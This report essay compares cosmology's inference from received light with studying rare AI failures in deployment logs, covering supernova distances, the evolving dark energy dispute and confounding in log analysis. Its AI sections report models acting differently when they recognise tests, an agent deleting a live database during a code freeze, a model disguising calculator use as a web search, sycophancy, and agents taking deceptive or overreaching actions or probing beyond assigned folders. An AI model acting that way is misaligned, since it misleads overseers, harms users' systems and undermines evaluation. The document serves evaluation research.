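# Can cosmology's methods guide the evaluation of rare AI failures seen only in deployment?

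## Why some AI failures can be studied only in deployment logs

Cosmologists, who study the universe as a whole, cannot rerun it or change something in it to see what happens, so they work from the light that reaches them. AI evaluators can usually test a model (the trained program at the core of a chatbot) however they like. But some failures are too dangerous to cause on purpose, and others appear only once a great many people are using the system for their own ends. Evaluators have to study these failures through records of what already happened. The question is whether, and how far, cosmology's methods can guide that work.

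### Logs, failures and rates

Deployment logs record what users asked a released AI system and what it answered or did. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a log can hold the user's messages and any standing instructions, the model's replies (with its written-out reasoning, where the developer keeps that), its calls to tools such as a command line, the tools' output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. For a chatbot, this may be a page of text. An agent, a program in which a model chooses tools and acts on the results by itself, can make hundreds of tool calls in one run. It then matters whether the log links those calls, because a command that deletes a table can be harmless or disastrous depending on what came before it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts a system as logging whole runs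 only if it links the steps of each run to one another.

Few people can read these logs, and even they see only part of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Although they work at OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, they had to leave out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to such use. Outsiders see even less. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic (2026) let three research groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations with its Claude models. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can lead to misleading categories, and that such mistakes are hard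 to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about having used a tool. A second model checked each sampled reply against a fixed definition of the behaviour, so the published figures measure how often that model flagged a reply. A failure rate is the share of a system's replies that show the behaviour. Because these shares are small, they are usually given per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the assistant. For OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, the rate of fabricated facts was 322 per 100,000, or about one reply in 310. The rate for self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000, or about one in 27,000.

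Failure rates in different units can't be compared directly. Willison, who keeps a weblog on AI, quotes an Anthropic finding of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Comparing these figures with a rate per 100,000 turns requires knowing how long the conversations ran and how common each topic is. News stories are even harder to use, because reporters hear about an agent that deleted a database but not about all the agents that didn't. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) points out that incident reports yield no rates unless someone knows the population they came from.

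A low rate can still mean a lot of failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times in a billion. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so one conversation per user would reach that total. A hundred failures would be serious if each involved an agent wiping a company's records. An evaluator who tried a million typical conversations before release would expect a tenth of a case, and would have about a 90% chance of finding none. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the term "black swans" for rare catastrophic failures of this sort, which evaluation misses because a released system meets far more inputs than its testers can try.

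### Why not provoke the failure in a test?

Evaluators would normally test for a failure they suspect, but one obstacle is that the test itself can cause the harm. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased agent allowed to act on live systems may leak data or break things during the evaluation meant to forecast such harms. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had got into real companies' systems.

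The other obstacle is that models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Even if a model behaves the same way when tested, the test questions may be unlike anything its users ask. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, warn that the commonly used static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, have validity problems when used to anticipate real-world safety.

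How much any of this matters depends on the failure, and it is easy to run three different cases together.

Evaluators can safely reproduce some failures in a sealed copy of the environment where they happened. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The published account attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation offline in two versions, one with software tests that ran on the live database and one with tests that ran on a temporary database. Current models wiped the rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. The team covered 96 reported incidents in 108 replications, 89% of which produced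 the reported harm. Across five current models, agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause in place, and in at most 1% without it.

That is strong evidence about causes, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. The rates of 18% to 33% apply only when the hazard is present. Only someone with the companies' logs, which Wang and colleagues did not have, can find out how common the hazard is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one coding session in 100,000 has a dangerously shared database and that agents fail in a quarter of those. The rate in ordinary use is then one session in 400,000. If the hazard is a hundred times more common, the rate is one in 4,000.

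An evaluator could reproduce other failures only at some risk. For example, testing whether an agent would leak a company's data if it had free access to the company's real systems means giving it that access. An offline copy removes the danger but is less realistic, because a working company's files and network keep changing. Williams and colleagues tried to restore the realism by having a second model simulate the replies of real tools. They then showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs. Once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the matching code, past tool calls and read-only versions of network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So as simulators improve, some failures that were risky to reproduce become safe to reproduce.

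In the remaining cases, nobody can bound a test's worst outcome beforehand. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. They had based their belief that the test would be safe on the same understanding of the bomb that the test was meant to check.

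Other failures are missed before deployment because nobody has thought to test for them. They need not be dangerous or even difficult to reproduce. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then rolled it back because the model was sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, and a few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked it. "Calculator hacking" is a clearer example. GPT-5.1 used its web-browsing tool to do sums while presenting the action as a search, which is harmless to reproduce once somebody has described it. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an automated audit of replayed conversations would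 have caught this before release. The result is encouraging, but it was found in hindsight and concerns one fairly common behaviour.

How long a failure can be studied only in deployment logs depends on why it is missing from tests. If nobody foresaw the failure, anyone can write a test for it once someone has noticed and named it. A failure that is too dangerous to trigger may never be studied outside the logs.

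### One universe, seen from one place

Cosmologists are in that last position with their whole subject. Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, points out that because there is only one universe, nobody can re-run it under altered conditions or compare it with others of its kind. The lack of anything to compare it with is the more unusual limit. A geologist can't re-run the Rio Grande either, but can compare it with other rivers. When cosmologists found that the faint radiation left over from the early universe varied less than expected across large angles on the sky, some put it down to chance and others thought it needed an explanation. Comparison with a second universe would help settle the question, but there is none to observe.

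Cosmologists also cannot change where they observe from. A traveller moving at almost the speed of light for 10,000 years would still be inside our galaxy, and 20,000 years of recording would barely alter the view, because the universe is more than ten billion years old. Ellis compares this to working out what the Earth is like from the top of one mountain. The light we receive from the Andromeda galaxy left it two million years ago, and light from the most distant galaxies left them billions of years ago. When we look farther out, we see sources as they were longer ago, when they were younger and may have shone differently, and we see them through whatever matter lies in between.

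Like that light, a deployment log records past events that the investigator had no part in. Studying either one depends on observational inference, which means drawing conclusions about a system from data it produced without any intervention by the investigator. A developer can run its model again, which a cosmologist cannot do with the universe, so the comparison is only as strong as the reasons for not testing the model.

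The alternative is intervention: setting one factor from outside, so that the investigator can credit what follows to that factor. Wang and colleagues write the effect of a hazard H on a harm h as

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, minus the probability when the experimenter takes it away. The "do" marks that somebody set the hazard and did not merely find it there. For the Replit rebuild the difference is about one half minus zero. A reader of logs can work out only how often harm occurred in sessions that happened to contain the hazard, and those sessions may be unusual in other ways. Teams that let test code touch a live database may also write vaguer instructions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general result: without assumptions about causes, observed frequencies do not settle what an intervention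 would do.

Intervening is not always the better choice, even when it is safe. Jiang and Colditz wanted to know whether curious agents, those that open files they don't need, go on to look where they shouldn't. If they had told an agent to be curious, they would have observed obedience instead, so they assigned the tasks but didn't manipulate how curious the agents were.

Observers also have to worry about systematic errors, which push all measurements the same way and do not shrink as data accumulate, unlike random errors, which scatter in both directions and tend to average out. If dust dims a set of distant stars and nobody allows for it, every one of them will seem farther away than it is, and measuring ten thousand more such stars will only make astronomers surer of the wrong distance. A similar error can affect forecasts of AI failures. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's failure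 rates by replaying recorded conversations with it, and predicted 1.7 incidents of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns. The rate in actual use was 35.2. They trace most of the gap to differences between the replay setup and the real product. If they are right, a replay ten times as large would have given much the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

### Earlier comparisons

Jiang and Colditz have made the most developed attempt to study AI with methods from another observational science, in their case epidemiology. They modeled their study on the Nurses' Health Study, which followed smokers without having assigned anyone to smoke. They followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each and found that the odds of an agent probing beyond its assigned folder were about twice as high if it had already shown curiosity in that task (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55).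 But the agents worked in a virtual environment built for the study, and Jiang and Colditz say the numbers do not describe agents in real use.

Others make the comparison in passing. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* likens advanced AI to the weather, the economy, and organisms that biologists study in the wild. *Trans-Humeanism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to astronomy but raises a doubt. The planets' orbits stayed the same while people worked out gravity from them, but AI developers keep changing their models while researchers are still studying them.

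No published work seems to compare cosmology with the evaluation of AI failures at any length. This report therefore draws on two literatures. In the first, cosmologists and philosophers discuss how to learn about a universe they can observe but can't experiment on. The second consists of studies of AI logs and incidents, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

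## How cosmologists infer the expansion history from light already received

The expansion history is how fast the universe was expanding at each time in its past. Cosmologists infer it by measuring the redshifts and distances of many distant objects and using a theory of gravity to connect the two. This is one of the best examples of learning a system's past from records alone, so the details matter for anyone who hopes to do something similar with deployment logs.

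### Redshift

Light stretches along with the space it crosses. The redshift z measures how much:

1 + z = (wavelength on arrival) / (wavelength at emission).

Astronomers know the wavelength at emission because each kind of atom gives off light at fixed wavelengths, which physicists have measured in the laboratory. Hydrogen has a red line at 656 nanometres. If that line appears at 984 nanometres in a galaxy's spectrum, its redshift z is 0.5, and the distances between widely separated galaxies have grown by a factor of 1.5 since the light left that galaxy.

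Redshift gives only the total stretching since the light left its source, not how long the stretching took. Cosmologists infer the time from the source's distance, because light travels at a known speed and so takes longer to arrive from farther away.

### Distance from a candle or a ruler

A standard candle is an object whose true luminosity L is known. The fainter it looks, the farther away it is. If F is the light received per unit area, the luminosity distance D_L follows from

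F = L / (4π D_L²).

The best candles for this purpose are type Ia supernovae, which are thermonuclear explosions of white dwarfs (the dense remnants of stars like the Sun). Phillips found in 1993 that their peak luminosities vary by a factor of three and that the more luminous ones fade more slowly, as Riess, Filippenko and colleagues recount in *Observational Evidence from Supernovae for an Accelerating Universe and a Cosmological Constant*. Astronomers can therefore correct each supernova's luminosity for how fast it fades, and also for its colour, which partly reflects dust. These corrections leave a scatter of about 15% in luminosity, or 7% in distance, according to *Union3.1* (Hoyt, Rubin and colleagues, 2026).

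Astronomers state brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which larger numbers are fainter and five magnitudes make a factor of 100. The distance in magnitudes, μ, is then

μ = 5 log₁₀(D_L / 1 Mpc) + 25,

where a megaparsec (Mpc) is 3.26 million light-years. In practice they estimate it as

μ = m + αx − βc − M − (smaller corrections).

Here m is the supernova's peak magnitude as seen from Earth, x describes how slowly it faded, c is its colour, and M is the true brightness of a typical type Ia supernova. One of the smaller corrections accounts for the mass of the supernova's galaxy, since supernovae in heavy galaxies come out 5 to 10% more luminous for reasons not yet understood. Another allows for the faint supernovae that a telescope misses.

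Cosmologists do not know the supernovae's absolute magnitude, M, well enough in advance, so supernovae give only relative distances. An error in M changes every inferred distance by the same factor, so it cancels when supernovae are compared. The current dispute is about errors that do not cancel because they affect nearby supernovae but not distant ones.

A standard ruler is a length whose true size is known, so the angle it spans on the sky gives its distance. For its first few hundred thousand years the universe was a hot plasma, and sound waves travelled through it. When the plasma cooled into gas, the waves stalled and left slightly more matter at a set distance from where each had begun. The expansion has since stretched that distance to about 147 Mpc, and galaxies today are a little more likely to be that far apart than slightly nearer or farther. Cosmologists call this pattern baryon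 acoustic oscillations (BAO) and use its length as a standard ruler.

If the ruler has length r_d and the galaxies are at distance D_M, measured as it would be today, the ruler spans an angle r_d / D_M across the sky. Along the line of sight it spans a small interval of redshift, r_d H(z) / c, where H(z) is the expansion rate at redshift z and c now stands for the speed of light. Measuring this interval gives the expansion rate directly, which supernovae cannot do. Cosmologists get the ruler's length from the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the same plasma. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of that length at 0.2%, assuming physicists' account of the early universe is correct.

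### From distances to the expansion rate

Consider light crossing the universe while its redshift changes by a small amount dz. If space is expanding fast, that much stretching takes little time, and the light covers little ground. If space is expanding slowly, the light gets farther. Adding up all the steps gives, for a flat universe,

D_M(z) = c ∫₀ᶻ dz′ / H(z′), and D_L = (1 + z) D_M.

The factor of 1 + z is there because expansion reduces each photon's energy and spaces the photons out, which makes a supernova look fainter than its distance alone would.

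The theory comes in through H(z). In general relativity, the contents of the universe determine how fast it expands. For a flat universe, one where ordinary geometry holds over the largest distances, the Friedmann equation is

H(z)² = H₀² [Ωm (1 + z)³ + (1 − Ωm) f(z)].

H₀ is the expansion rate today (different methods still give different values, a problem known as the Hubble tension). Ωm is the share of today's energy density that is matter, around 0.3. The rest is dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion speed up, and f(z) is its density at redshift z compared with now. The matter term contains a cube because matter thins out as the volume of space grows. In the standard model, ΛCDM, dark energy is a cosmological constant, Λ, with a constant density, so f(z) = 1 at all times. Radiation also belongs in the equation but has little effect at the redshifts where supernovae are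 visible.

When light left a supernova now seen at z = 0.5, the expansion rate was √(0.3 × 3.375 + 0.7) = 1.31 times today's in a flat universe with Ωm = 0.3 and Λ. In a flat universe of matter alone, it was √3.375 = 1.84 times today's, so the light travelled a shorter distance for the same redshift. Integrating c/H(z) from z = 0 to 0.5 gives a comoving distance D_M of 0.441 c/H₀ with Λ and 0.367 c/H₀ without it. Multiplying by 1 + z = 1.5 gives luminosity distances of 0.661 and 0.551 c/H₀. H₀ cancels in their ratio, so the difference in magnitudes is 5 log₁₀(0.661/0.551), or about 0.40, and the supernova would look about 31% fainter in the universe with Λ.

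Two other universes are worth adding, although they are not flat and need a slightly longer distance formula.

| Universe | Luminosity distance at z = 0.5, in c/H₀ | Fainter than in the matter-only case by |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, matter only | 0.551 | – |
| Matter density 0.3, no Λ | 0.599 | 0.18 mag |
| Empty, expanding at a constant speed | 0.625 | 0.28 mag |
| Flat, matter density 0.3, with Λ | 0.661 | 0.40 mag |

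The ruler gives a similar test. If H₀ is 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, a 147 Mpc length at z = 0.5 spans about 4.5 degrees of sky in the universe with Λ and about 5.4 degrees in the flat, matter-only universe.

### The 1998 result

By the 1990s nearly all cosmologists thought gravity was slowing the expansion, but they didn't know by how much. The last two rows of the table differ by only 0.12 magnitudes, while the corrected brightness of a single supernova scatters by about 0.15, so one supernova can't distinguish between them. Averaging sixteen can reduce the error to about 0.04.

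Sixteen distant supernovae is what Riess and colleagues had, along with 34 nearby ones for comparison. The distant ones were on average 10 to 15% farther away than they should have been in a universe with a matter density of 0.2 and no Λ. A positive Λ came out at 3.0σ with one method of fitting the light curves and 4.0σ with another. (A result at 3σ lies three standard errors from what the rival hypothesis predicts. Chance alone produces a deviation that large about once in 370 tries.)

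A rival team reached the same conclusion from 42 distant supernovae and 18 nearby ones. In *Measurements of Omega and Lambda from 42 High-Redshift Supernovae*, Perlmutter, Aldering and colleagues found a matter density of 0.28 for a flat universe, which leaves 0.72 for Λ, and were 99% confident that Λ is above zero. Filippenko reports in *Einstein's Biggest Blunder?* that supernovae at a redshift of about 0.5 look roughly 25% fainter than they would in a universe with a matter density of 0.3 and no Λ.

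The second team's early work had favored little or no Λ. *Measurements of the Cosmological Parameters Omega and Lambda*, based on the team's first seven distant supernovae, gave a Λ share of 0.06 for a flat universe, with a 95% upper limit of 0.51. Perlmutter and colleagues later recalibrated those seven and got much the same answer, so the conclusion changed mostly because the team had more supernovae.

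That left systematic errors, such as dust or a difference between ancient supernovae and recent ones. Riess and colleagues considered these and several others, including a search that picks up only unusually bright supernovae, and found none that would reconcile the data with a universe without Λ. They also wrote that confidence in the result depended on understanding such errors, not on enlarging the sample. Later research has mostly supported them.

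### Why nobody can simply read off what dark energy does

The 1998 data showed that something like Λ exists. Whether it is really constant is a much harder question, and the reason is mathematical.

Physicists describe dark energy by its equation of state w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Λ has w = −1 at all times. If w varies, the density follows from an integral,

f(z) = exp[3 ∫₀ᶻ (1 + w(z′)) dz′ / (1 + z′)].

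That density goes into H(z), which goes into the integral for distance, so w affects the data only after two rounds of averaging. To recover w, an analyst would have to differentiate the measured distances twice, magnifying the noise each time.

Distances depend only weakly on w. Changing w from −1 to −0.9 for all time reduces the distance to an object at z = 0.5 by only 1.6%, which makes it 0.035 magnitudes brighter. If w instead swung between −1.5 and −0.5, completing a cycle each time 1 + z grew by a tenth, the dark-energy density would vary by about 2.4% and the distance to z = 0.5 would change by less than 0.1%, too little for any current survey to detect. Weinberg and White (2025), in *Dark Energy*, call it nearly impossible to constrain a general history of w(z).

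Analysts therefore assume a simple form and fit its two parameters:

w = w₀ + wa (1 − a), with a = 1/(1 + z).

Here w₀ is the value of w today, and wa sets how much it differed in the past. Λ corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wa = 0. This straight line approximates many physical models well enough for present data. But if the true w varied in a more complicated way, the fit would still give two numbers describing the nearest straight line.

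### The dispute over evolving dark energy

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a four-metre telescope in Arizona, records 5,000 spectra at a time. Abdul Karim and colleagues used it to measure the BAO ruler with more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. ΛCDM fits the DESI distances, the microwave background and the supernovae well when each is taken alone, but each fit gives a somewhat different matter density. Letting w vary brings the three into closer agreement.

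For DESI plus the microwave background, the w₀–wa model lowers χ², the standard measure of misfit, by 12.5 relative to Λ. Two extra parameters always improve a fit somewhat, but if Λ were true, an improvement of at least 12.5 would occur with probability exp(−12.5/2), about one in 520, which corresponds to 3.1σ. Adding supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey (DES) raises the significance to 4.2σ, while adding Pantheon+, a supernova compilation from many telescopes, lowers it to 2.8σ.

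The best fit with the DES supernovae has w₀ = −0.752 and wa = −0.86. If these values are right, dark energy grew denser until z was about 0.4, peaked at roughly 10% above its present density, and has thinned out since. Its w would have been below −1 while it grew denser and above −1 afterward. Weinberg and White point out that w cannot cross −1 in any model with a single scalar field, the simplest kind of evolving dark energy.

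The choice of supernovae matters so much because they give only relative distances, so the test depends on comparing nearby ones with those at z around 0.5. In the DES data, the nearest group differs by 0.04 magnitudes, or 2% in distance, from the ΛCDM model that best fits DESI and the microwave background. In Pantheon+ it doesn't, and ΛCDM fits that sample as well as the evolving model does. This comparison is hard to get right. DES observed its distant supernovae with one camera, but its 194 nearby ones came from other surveys with other instruments.

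Efstathiou (2024), in *Evolving Dark Energy or Supernovae Systematics?*, compared the brightnesses of supernovae that appear in both catalogues. The catalogues agreed to about 0.01 magnitudes on average for 145 distant supernovae but differed by about 0.05 for 118 nearby ones, a mismatch of about 0.04 between near and far. When Efstathiou subtracted 0.04 magnitudes from the nearby DES supernovae, the DES sample no longer showed a significant preference for evolving dark energy. The preference is therefore sensitive to an offset of this size, but the test doesn't establish which catalogue was wrong.

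The DES team replied that most of the mismatch was legitimate. In *Comparing the DES-SN5YR and Pantheon+ SN cosmology analyses*, Vincenzi, Kessler and colleagues (2025) reproduced an offset of 0.042 magnitudes and attributed 0.018 of it to better modelling of supernovae and their host galaxies. Another 0.016 arose because distant supernovae were selected differently for the two catalogues, which therefore needed different corrections for the faint ones missed. The remaining 0.008 was unexplained. With the older Pantheon+ modelling put back in, the preference for evolving dark energy fell only from 3.9σ to 3.3σ (both figures use DESI's first-year data).

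The DES team then recalibrated its own data. In *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025) used new observations of white dwarfs to put the surveys on a common brightness scale, retrained the light-curve model, and replaced an approximate formula for dust with the exact one. These changes lowered the significance from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. Both the preprint and the journal version, published in 2026, report that this corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of evolving dark energy, which the team calls a weak preference.

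Astronomers still disagree about what this means for the earlier reply. Hoyt and colleagues write that calibration inaccuracies and a software bug caused 0.022 of the 0.024 magnitudes that the DES team had attributed to supernova modelling and selection. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) still consider the original explanation sound. They also point out that the recalibration moved the dark-energy result from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ but moved the combined result by 1σ, because the combined result depends on exactly where several constraints cross.

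Hoyt and colleagues found a separate error in the host-galaxy masses. Union3, a third compilation, had no measured mass for 1,092 of its 2,087 supernovae, so its compilers filled in a standard value. They chose a high value for nearby galaxies because older searches had pointed telescopes at big galaxies. That value was too high, since most of the nearby supernovae with missing masses came from newer searches that scan the sky without picking targets. In Pantheon+, the nearby masses were too low. Remeasuring the masses consistently cut the disagreement between the two catalogues over nearby distances from more than 0.03 magnitudes to 0.01.

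| Supernovae added to DESI and the microwave background | Preference for evolving dark energy in 2025 | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1σ | – |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ (Hoyt and colleagues) |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ (Hoyt and colleagues) |
| DES | 4.2σ | 3.2σ (Popovic and colleagues), 3.4σ (Hoyt and colleagues) |

The corrections went in both directions and the three samples now roughly agree, which is some reason to trust them. Camilleri and colleagues have since merged Pantheon+ and DES into one set of 2,884 supernovae and find a 3.3σ preference for evolution, though Bayesian measures support it only weakly. In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the preference survived when they allowed for the surveys having misjudged the size of their errors or how far they share them.

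But agreement among supernova catalogues can't rule out a problem elsewhere. Some of the light of the microwave background scattered off free electrons on its way here, and the amount of scattering affects the matter density that cosmologists infer. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) assumes more scattering than the Planck satellite's measurements indicate. It then finds no evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI and the microwave background, and less than 2σ when supernovae are added. *Deus ex H0* (2026) argues more broadly that the preference for evolving dark energy depends on assumptions about the early universe. By contrast, *Dark Energy Survey* (2026) reports a 3.2σ preference for evolving dark energy without any DESI data. It uses the survey's own BAO measurement, but its supernova data are from before the recalibration.

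In *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, Lahav and Shah (2026) reach the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". That seems right, because physicists customarily require 5σ before claiming a discovery, and a preference that calibration can shift by 1σ falls well short of that.

New supernovae should help more than further work on the old ones. *The LEMAITRE project* (2026) describes about 3,300 supernovae from three samples not yet used for this purpose, including about 2,800 nearby ones observed with a single telescope. *Calibrating the cosmic distance ladder for independent dark energy constraints* (Van den Abeele, 2026) gives the project's target for calibration error as under 0.4% in distance, about a fifth of the disputed 2%. The European space telescope Euclid will eventually contribute too. Its first major data release, on 12 November 2026, covered more than 900 million galaxies but included no cosmological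 results, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), in *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, expects none before mid-2027.

### What made the inference possible

Cosmologists have been able to infer the expansion history partly because they needed to estimate so few parameters. In a flat universe with a cosmological constant, Λ, the matter density alone fixes the shape of the curve that relates supernova brightness to redshift. The w₀–wa model adds two parameters, which is enough to make a settled result disputed.

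Cosmologists also had many supernovae to combine, all of which exploded in the same expanding universe and so share the same cosmological parameters. A single supernova gives a distance to within about 7%, which is too imprecise to distinguish a cosmological constant (Λ) from its rivals. Combining a hundred can bring the random error below 1%, but it doesn't reduce the calibration error between nearby and distant supernovae.

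Finally, cosmologists had general relativity, which links the contents of the universe to the redshifts and brightnesses they measured. Without it, they could have fitted a smooth curve to the measurements but not inferred what the universe contains. Theoretical assumptions can also greatly strengthen a result. When Riess and colleagues left both the matter density and the curvature of space free, their supernovae favoured a positive Λ at 3.0σ or 4.0σ, depending on the fitting method. Assuming flat space raised these figures to 7σ and 9σ with the same supernovae.

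## What observation can show about causes without intervention

Astronomers could not intervene on supernovae, but in 1998 they used observations of them, interpreted with general relativity, to infer that something is speeding up the expansion of the universe. People who study deployment logs have no comparable theory. They can count how often failures occur with long conversations, unclear instructions or a particular tool, but they need assumptions from outside the logs to call any of these a cause.

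### Finding a factor and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the "do" notation that Wang and colleagues used for their hazards. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be true. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X true in every case, overriding its usual causes and intervening on nothing else. A storm often follows a low barometer reading, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary probability of a storm.

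Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log holds a million conversations, of which 250,000 are long. Some failure occurs in 124 of every 100,000 long conversations but in only 23 of every 100,000 short ones. It would be natural to propose a limit on length. But suppose also that a fifth of the conversations concern hard tasks, that hard tasks tend to take longer, and that length by itself does nothing. The full record might then look like this:

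| Tasks | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 failures in 700,000 (10 per 100,000) | 10 failures in 100,000 (10 per 100,000) |
| Hard | 100 failures in 50,000 (200 per 100,000) | 300 failures in 150,000 (200 per 100,000) |
| All | 170 failures in 750,000 (23 per 100,000) | 310 failures in 250,000 (124 per 100,000) |

On easy tasks, long conversations fail exactly as often as short ones, and the same goes for hard tasks. The gap in the bottom row arises because hard tasks make up 60% of the long conversations and only 7% of the short ones. Difficulty is a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. If the developer made every conversation long, the failure rate would be

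P(failure | do(long)) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 48 per 100,000,

and if it made every conversation short, the rate would be the same 48. That is also the rate now, so a limit on length would prevent nothing.

Task difficulty could plausibly play this role in real logs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them.

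Other mechanisms would produce the same numbers in the bottom row. Perhaps long conversations overload the model and difficulty has nothing to do with it. In that case, P(failure | do(short)) is 23 per 100,000, and a limit on length would cut the failures in a million conversations from 480 to about 227. Or perhaps the failures come first, and users whose agent has broken something stay on to get it fixed. A limit would then prevent no failures and would cut off people waiting for a repair. If the log records only length and failure, no analysis of it can distinguish these mechanisms, however many conversations it includes. This is an example of the general result from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal if nothing influences both X and Y and Y doesn't influence X. Experimenters ensure this by assigning X at random.

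An analyst can do better if the log also records difficulty. The observed failure rate for long conversations is an average over easy and hard tasks, weighted by how common each is among long conversations. The rate after an intervention uses the same ingredients, but weights them by how common each is among all conversations:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

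Here z is the level of difficulty. The formula for do(X) holds only if difficulty accounts for every link between length and failure except any effect of length on failure.

Finke's *In Praise of Observational Evidence* explains how to do the same calculation by giving unusual cases more weight. Only one in eight easy tasks leads to a long conversation, so each of those conversations counts eight times. Three in four hard tasks do, so each of those conversations counts 4/3 times. The 10 failures in long conversations on easy tasks become 80, and the 300 on hard tasks become 400. The total is 480 in a million, or 48 per 100,000 as before.

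Finke works in public health and wants to know whether having a skilled health worker at a birth in Ethiopia makes the child more likely to be vaccinated. An experiment would have to withhold skilled care from half the women in labour, so nobody will run one. Survey data exist, but educated mothers are more likely both to give birth in a clinic and to have their babies vaccinated, so the analyst has to adjust for education and any other factor that affects both. Finke concedes that the assumption that the data include all these confounders is "in a sense untestable", but thinks that researchers exaggerate the danger.

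The danger seems real for logs, because software doesn't record a task's difficulty, so somebody has to judge it. Suppose a second model labels each task in the invented log as easy or hard and is right 80% of the time. Adjusting for its labels gives 97 failures per 100,000 for long conversations and 26 for short ones, although length has no effect. About 70% of the spurious gap remains after an adjustment that most readers would assume had removed it.

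Analysts can catch some of these mistakes with a negative control, which means repeating the analysis on an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect. Finke's example is a cancer drug that appears to change patients' chances of being hit by a truck. If a log suggests that long conversations cause failures, analysts could repeat the analysis on failures in the first reply. A conversation's final length can't have caused those failures, so if long conversations also failed more often at the first reply, something else must link length to failure.

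Another mistake comes from sorting cases by how long they lasted. Several studies suggested that statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against cancer. They classified people as long-term users by how long they ended up taking the drug, and only people who stayed free of cancer could become long-term users. Finke recounts that in 2019 Dickerman and colleagues analyzed the records of 733,804 people as if they came from a trial with a fixed start, and the supposed benefit disappeared. A similar error could occur with conversation logs. If users tend to leave once an agent fails, only conversations without failures grow long, so longer conversations seem to protect against failure. To avoid this, an analyst could sort conversations by what had happened up to, say, the tenth turn and then count only later failures.

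### The philosophers' dispute over observation

In 1953 (1954 by some accounts), the cosmologists Hermann Bondi and Gerald Whitrow debated in a philosophy journal whether physical cosmology was a science. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) reports that Whitrow thought it was not. He held that opinion and personal taste should play no part in the main business of science, yet taste seemed to decide whether a cosmologist believed in the Big Bang or the steady-state theory. In the steady-state theory, the universe has always existed, and new matter appears as it expands. Bondi, who had helped to invent that theory, answered that scientists need to agree only on how to settle a question, and that cosmologists all accepted that observations could disprove their theories.

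By the mid-1960s, observations had disproved Bondi's steady-state theory. Radio astronomers found that the number of sources varied with redshift as expected in a Big Bang universe. Others discovered the microwave background, at about three degrees above absolute zero and close to the predicted temperature, and found too much helium for stars to have made most of it. Astronomers could test the theories without intervening because the theories implied different observations.

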